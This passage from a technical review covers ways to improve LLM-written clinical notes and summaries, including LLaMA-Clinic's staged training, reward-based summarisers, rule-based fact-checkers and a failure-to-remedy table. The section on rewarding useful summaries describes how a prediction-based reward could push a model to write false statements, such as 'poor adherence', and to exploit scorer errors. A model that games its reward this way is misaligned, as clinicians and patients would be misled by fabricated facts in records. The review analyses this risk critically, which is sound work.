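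A team should also choose whose corrections to use. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), clinicians mostly deleted and merged text, and how heavily they edited varied more between individuals than between specialties. A hundred corrections from a few careful editors, checked against the source, may be more useful than thousands from unselected clinicians, though the study didn't test this.

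### LLaMA-Clinic: four stages of training

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, combined several remedies in one model, LLaMA-Clinic. They started from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained it with low-rank adapters to write two sections of a clinic note from a conversation. There were four stages:

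1. Continued pretraining, another name for mid-training, on discharge summaries from the Boston hospital.
2. Instruction tuning on about 680 conversations, most of them synthetic. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the target notes in a format that physicians had agreed on.
3. DPO on a similar number of conversations, with Gemini's note as the better version and the model's own as the worse one.
4. DPO on physicians' choices, using 147 conversations. Three physicians picked the best and worst of three drafts and corrected small faults in the best.

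The researchers tried several combinations of the first three stages. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for the chat version of Llama 2, calculated against notes written by Gemini.

| Training | History section | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Instruction tuning, then DPO | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | 0.35 | 0.31 |
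| All three | 0.49 | 0.52 |

After instruction tuning, the chat model scored lower than it had before any training, partly because its notes were too wordy. DPO then raised its scores above that starting point. Some of that gain was to be expected, because DPO trained the model to prefer Gemini's notes and the test measured similarity to Gemini's notes.

Continued pretraining taught the model the style of discharge summaries but made it worse at following instructions and more likely to make things up. Later training stages fixed these problems, but the final scores were only slightly higher than without continued pretraining. The best score for the history section came from a base model that had skipped it. Continued pretraining had helped far more with chest X-rays, where the unlabelled reports were the same kind of text as the task, whereas discharge summaries are a poor match for clinic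 notes.

The fourth stage is the closest to a hospital's hundred examples. Two of the three physicians who chose between drafts said the notes contained fewer invented details after one round, but the paper gives no counts. The physicians' labelling also took longer than any other stage.

Three other physicians then rated notes for 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use in 90.4% of their evaluations. For readiness of the assessment and plan, its notes scored a tenth of a point out of five higher than notes written by physicians. (The paper gives the scores as 4.2 and 4.1 in one place and 4.1 and 4.0 in another.) Its accuracy was slightly lower, and Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small errors in a note that needs less editing. That would be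 worrying, because uncorrected errors stay in the record.

Gemini, the teacher model, scored highest on all three criteria. The four stages produced a model that came close to it at about a quarter of the running cost. A hospital that is allowed to use Gemini has less reason to go through the four stages.

### Rewarding useful summaries

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example summary for each source. The model writes a summary, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This appeals to hospitals with thousands of records and few good summaries, but the results depend on how well the score measures summary quality.

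*RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi et al., 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write summaries that help a second model predict what will happen to the patient. The summariser first learned from summaries written by GPT-5.4 mini. It then summarised discharge notes, and the second model used these summaries and the patient's medical codes to predict either readmission or future medication. The summariser received a higher reward when the prediction error was smaller.

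On data from 15,874 patients, the reward raised the score for predicting readmission from 0.701 to 0.725 (0.5 is guessing). Summaries from the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 0.708, so the small model had learned to select more useful facts for predicting readmission than its teacher did.

Clinicians use summaries for more than predicting readmission. A penicillin allergy may do little to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, so the reward does little to encourage the model to mention it. The reward could even favour false statements. If patients who miss their tablets often return to hospital, falsely writing "poor adherence" about a patient who seems likely to return could improve the prediction. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues had no clinician read the summaries and didn't measure whether the notes supported them, so nobody knows how often this happened.

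Scoring the claims in a summary is closer to what clinicians need. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for making claims that the source supports and for covering the important ones. In a comparison judged by GPT-5, the resulting notes had fewer omissions and hallucinations than those of an instruction-tuned model. The reward still depends on an automatic scorer, and training will exploit any error that the scorer regularly misses. Clinicians should test the result on measures that the reward did not include.

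### Checks at the time of writing

A hospital can also leave the model as it is and check each summary before anyone uses it. This requires no more examples and can catch errors in unusual cases that no training set covered.

Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker that reaches its verdicts through similarity matching and fixed rules, without a language model. It splits the summary and the record into single facts and matches them. The rules then look for conflicts in negation, numbers and timing, for states that can't occur together, and for missing facts, including treatments that a diagnosis implies. A hospital can inspect every rule, and the same input always gives the same result.

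The checker correctly classified 82% of the supported statements in 104 summaries and 69% of the unsupported ones. The published counts work out to about eleven flags per summary, nearly five of them false alarms, and about three unsupported statements missed. The checker doesn't correct what it flags, and a clinician would still have to read the whole summary to find what it missed. The counts also imply about nine unsupported statements per summary, which is hard to reconcile with the two clinicians' verdict that 97 of the 104 summaries were consistent with the record.

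*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) added a correction loop. The system selects the most relevant sentences from the source and drafts a summary, then repeatedly looks for unsupported sentences and rewrites them until the summary stabilises. It finds suspect sentences partly by measuring the model's attention to the source while generating them, and partly by asking a model whether the source supports them.

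On hospital notes, a model judge rated the system's hallucination at 1.88 out of 5, compared with 2.11 for a plain Llama 3.2 3B (lower is better). A survey of 23 people found a much larger difference, with average severity falling from 3.74 to 1.91 in one case and by similar amounts in two others. But the survey covered only those three cases, and in each the researchers compared the system's summary with a draft known to contain errors. The results show that the system can repair such errors, but not how often it would in practice. Most participants had no medical degree.

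The design is weaker on omissions. The correction step receives only the sentences selected at the start, so it can't restore facts from sentences the first step discarded. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* proposes a remedy that works with any model. The method lists the concepts in the full transcript, finds those missing from the draft and has the model add them. The hospital would still have to decide which missing concepts matter, or the note would grow to include every concept mentioned.

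All of these systems treat the source as correct, so a wrong dose in the record will pass.

### From failure to remedy

The gains below come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. A hospital should start with the remedy for its model's most harmful error and repeat its acceptance test after each change.

| Failure | Remedy | What it needs | Evidence so far |
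|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong headings, length or tone | A precise rule in the prompt, then a few more examples | Very little | Six examples greatly improved LIMA's structured answers |
| Unsupported statements learned from doctors' summaries | Clean the summaries, then try the old and new versions as preference pairs | The same hundred examples | Cleaning: 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, with a wide margin of error. Pairs: untested at this size |
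| Unsupported statements despite clean examples | Check each draft and rewrite the faulty parts | A capable checker | Fatehi and colleagues: passing notes rose from 26.8% to 75.2%, as judged by a model |
| Omissions of facts that are in the source | Compare the draft with the full source and add what is missing | Clinicians' rules on which facts matter | Fatehi and colleagues: coverage rose by about 17 points in rewritten notes |
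| Wordy or repetitive drafts | Learn from clinicians' corrections, after filtering them | Drafts, corrections and sources | Morse and colleagues: 17% shorter, but further from what clinicians wrote |
| Clinicians can pick the better draft but can't state the rule | Preference tuning | 147 conversations for Wang and colleagues, after earlier training; 4,500 pairs for Savage and colleagues | Savage and colleagues: 0.10 to 0.13 points out of 5 |
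| A small model doesn't know the type of text | A better base model, or mid-training on notes of the same type | A large store of unlabelled notes | Large gains on chest X-rays, no clear gain for LLaMA-Clinic |
| A small model fails on some patients | Send those cases to a larger model | A checker and access to the larger model | Fatehi and colleagues: 249 of 250 notes passed, at 1.74 times the cost of using the larger model alone |
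| Errors still falling as the training set grows | More checked examples, chosen from the groups with most errors | Clinicians' time | About 18% higher ROUGE-1 from a roughly tenfold increase on short dialogues |
| Facts missing from the source | Give the model more of the record, or leave that section to the doctor | Access to the other notes | More tuning would teach the model to guess |
| Gaps or contradictions passed over in silence | A rule in the prompt, and examples that flag them | Records altered to contain gaps and conflicts | No direct test |
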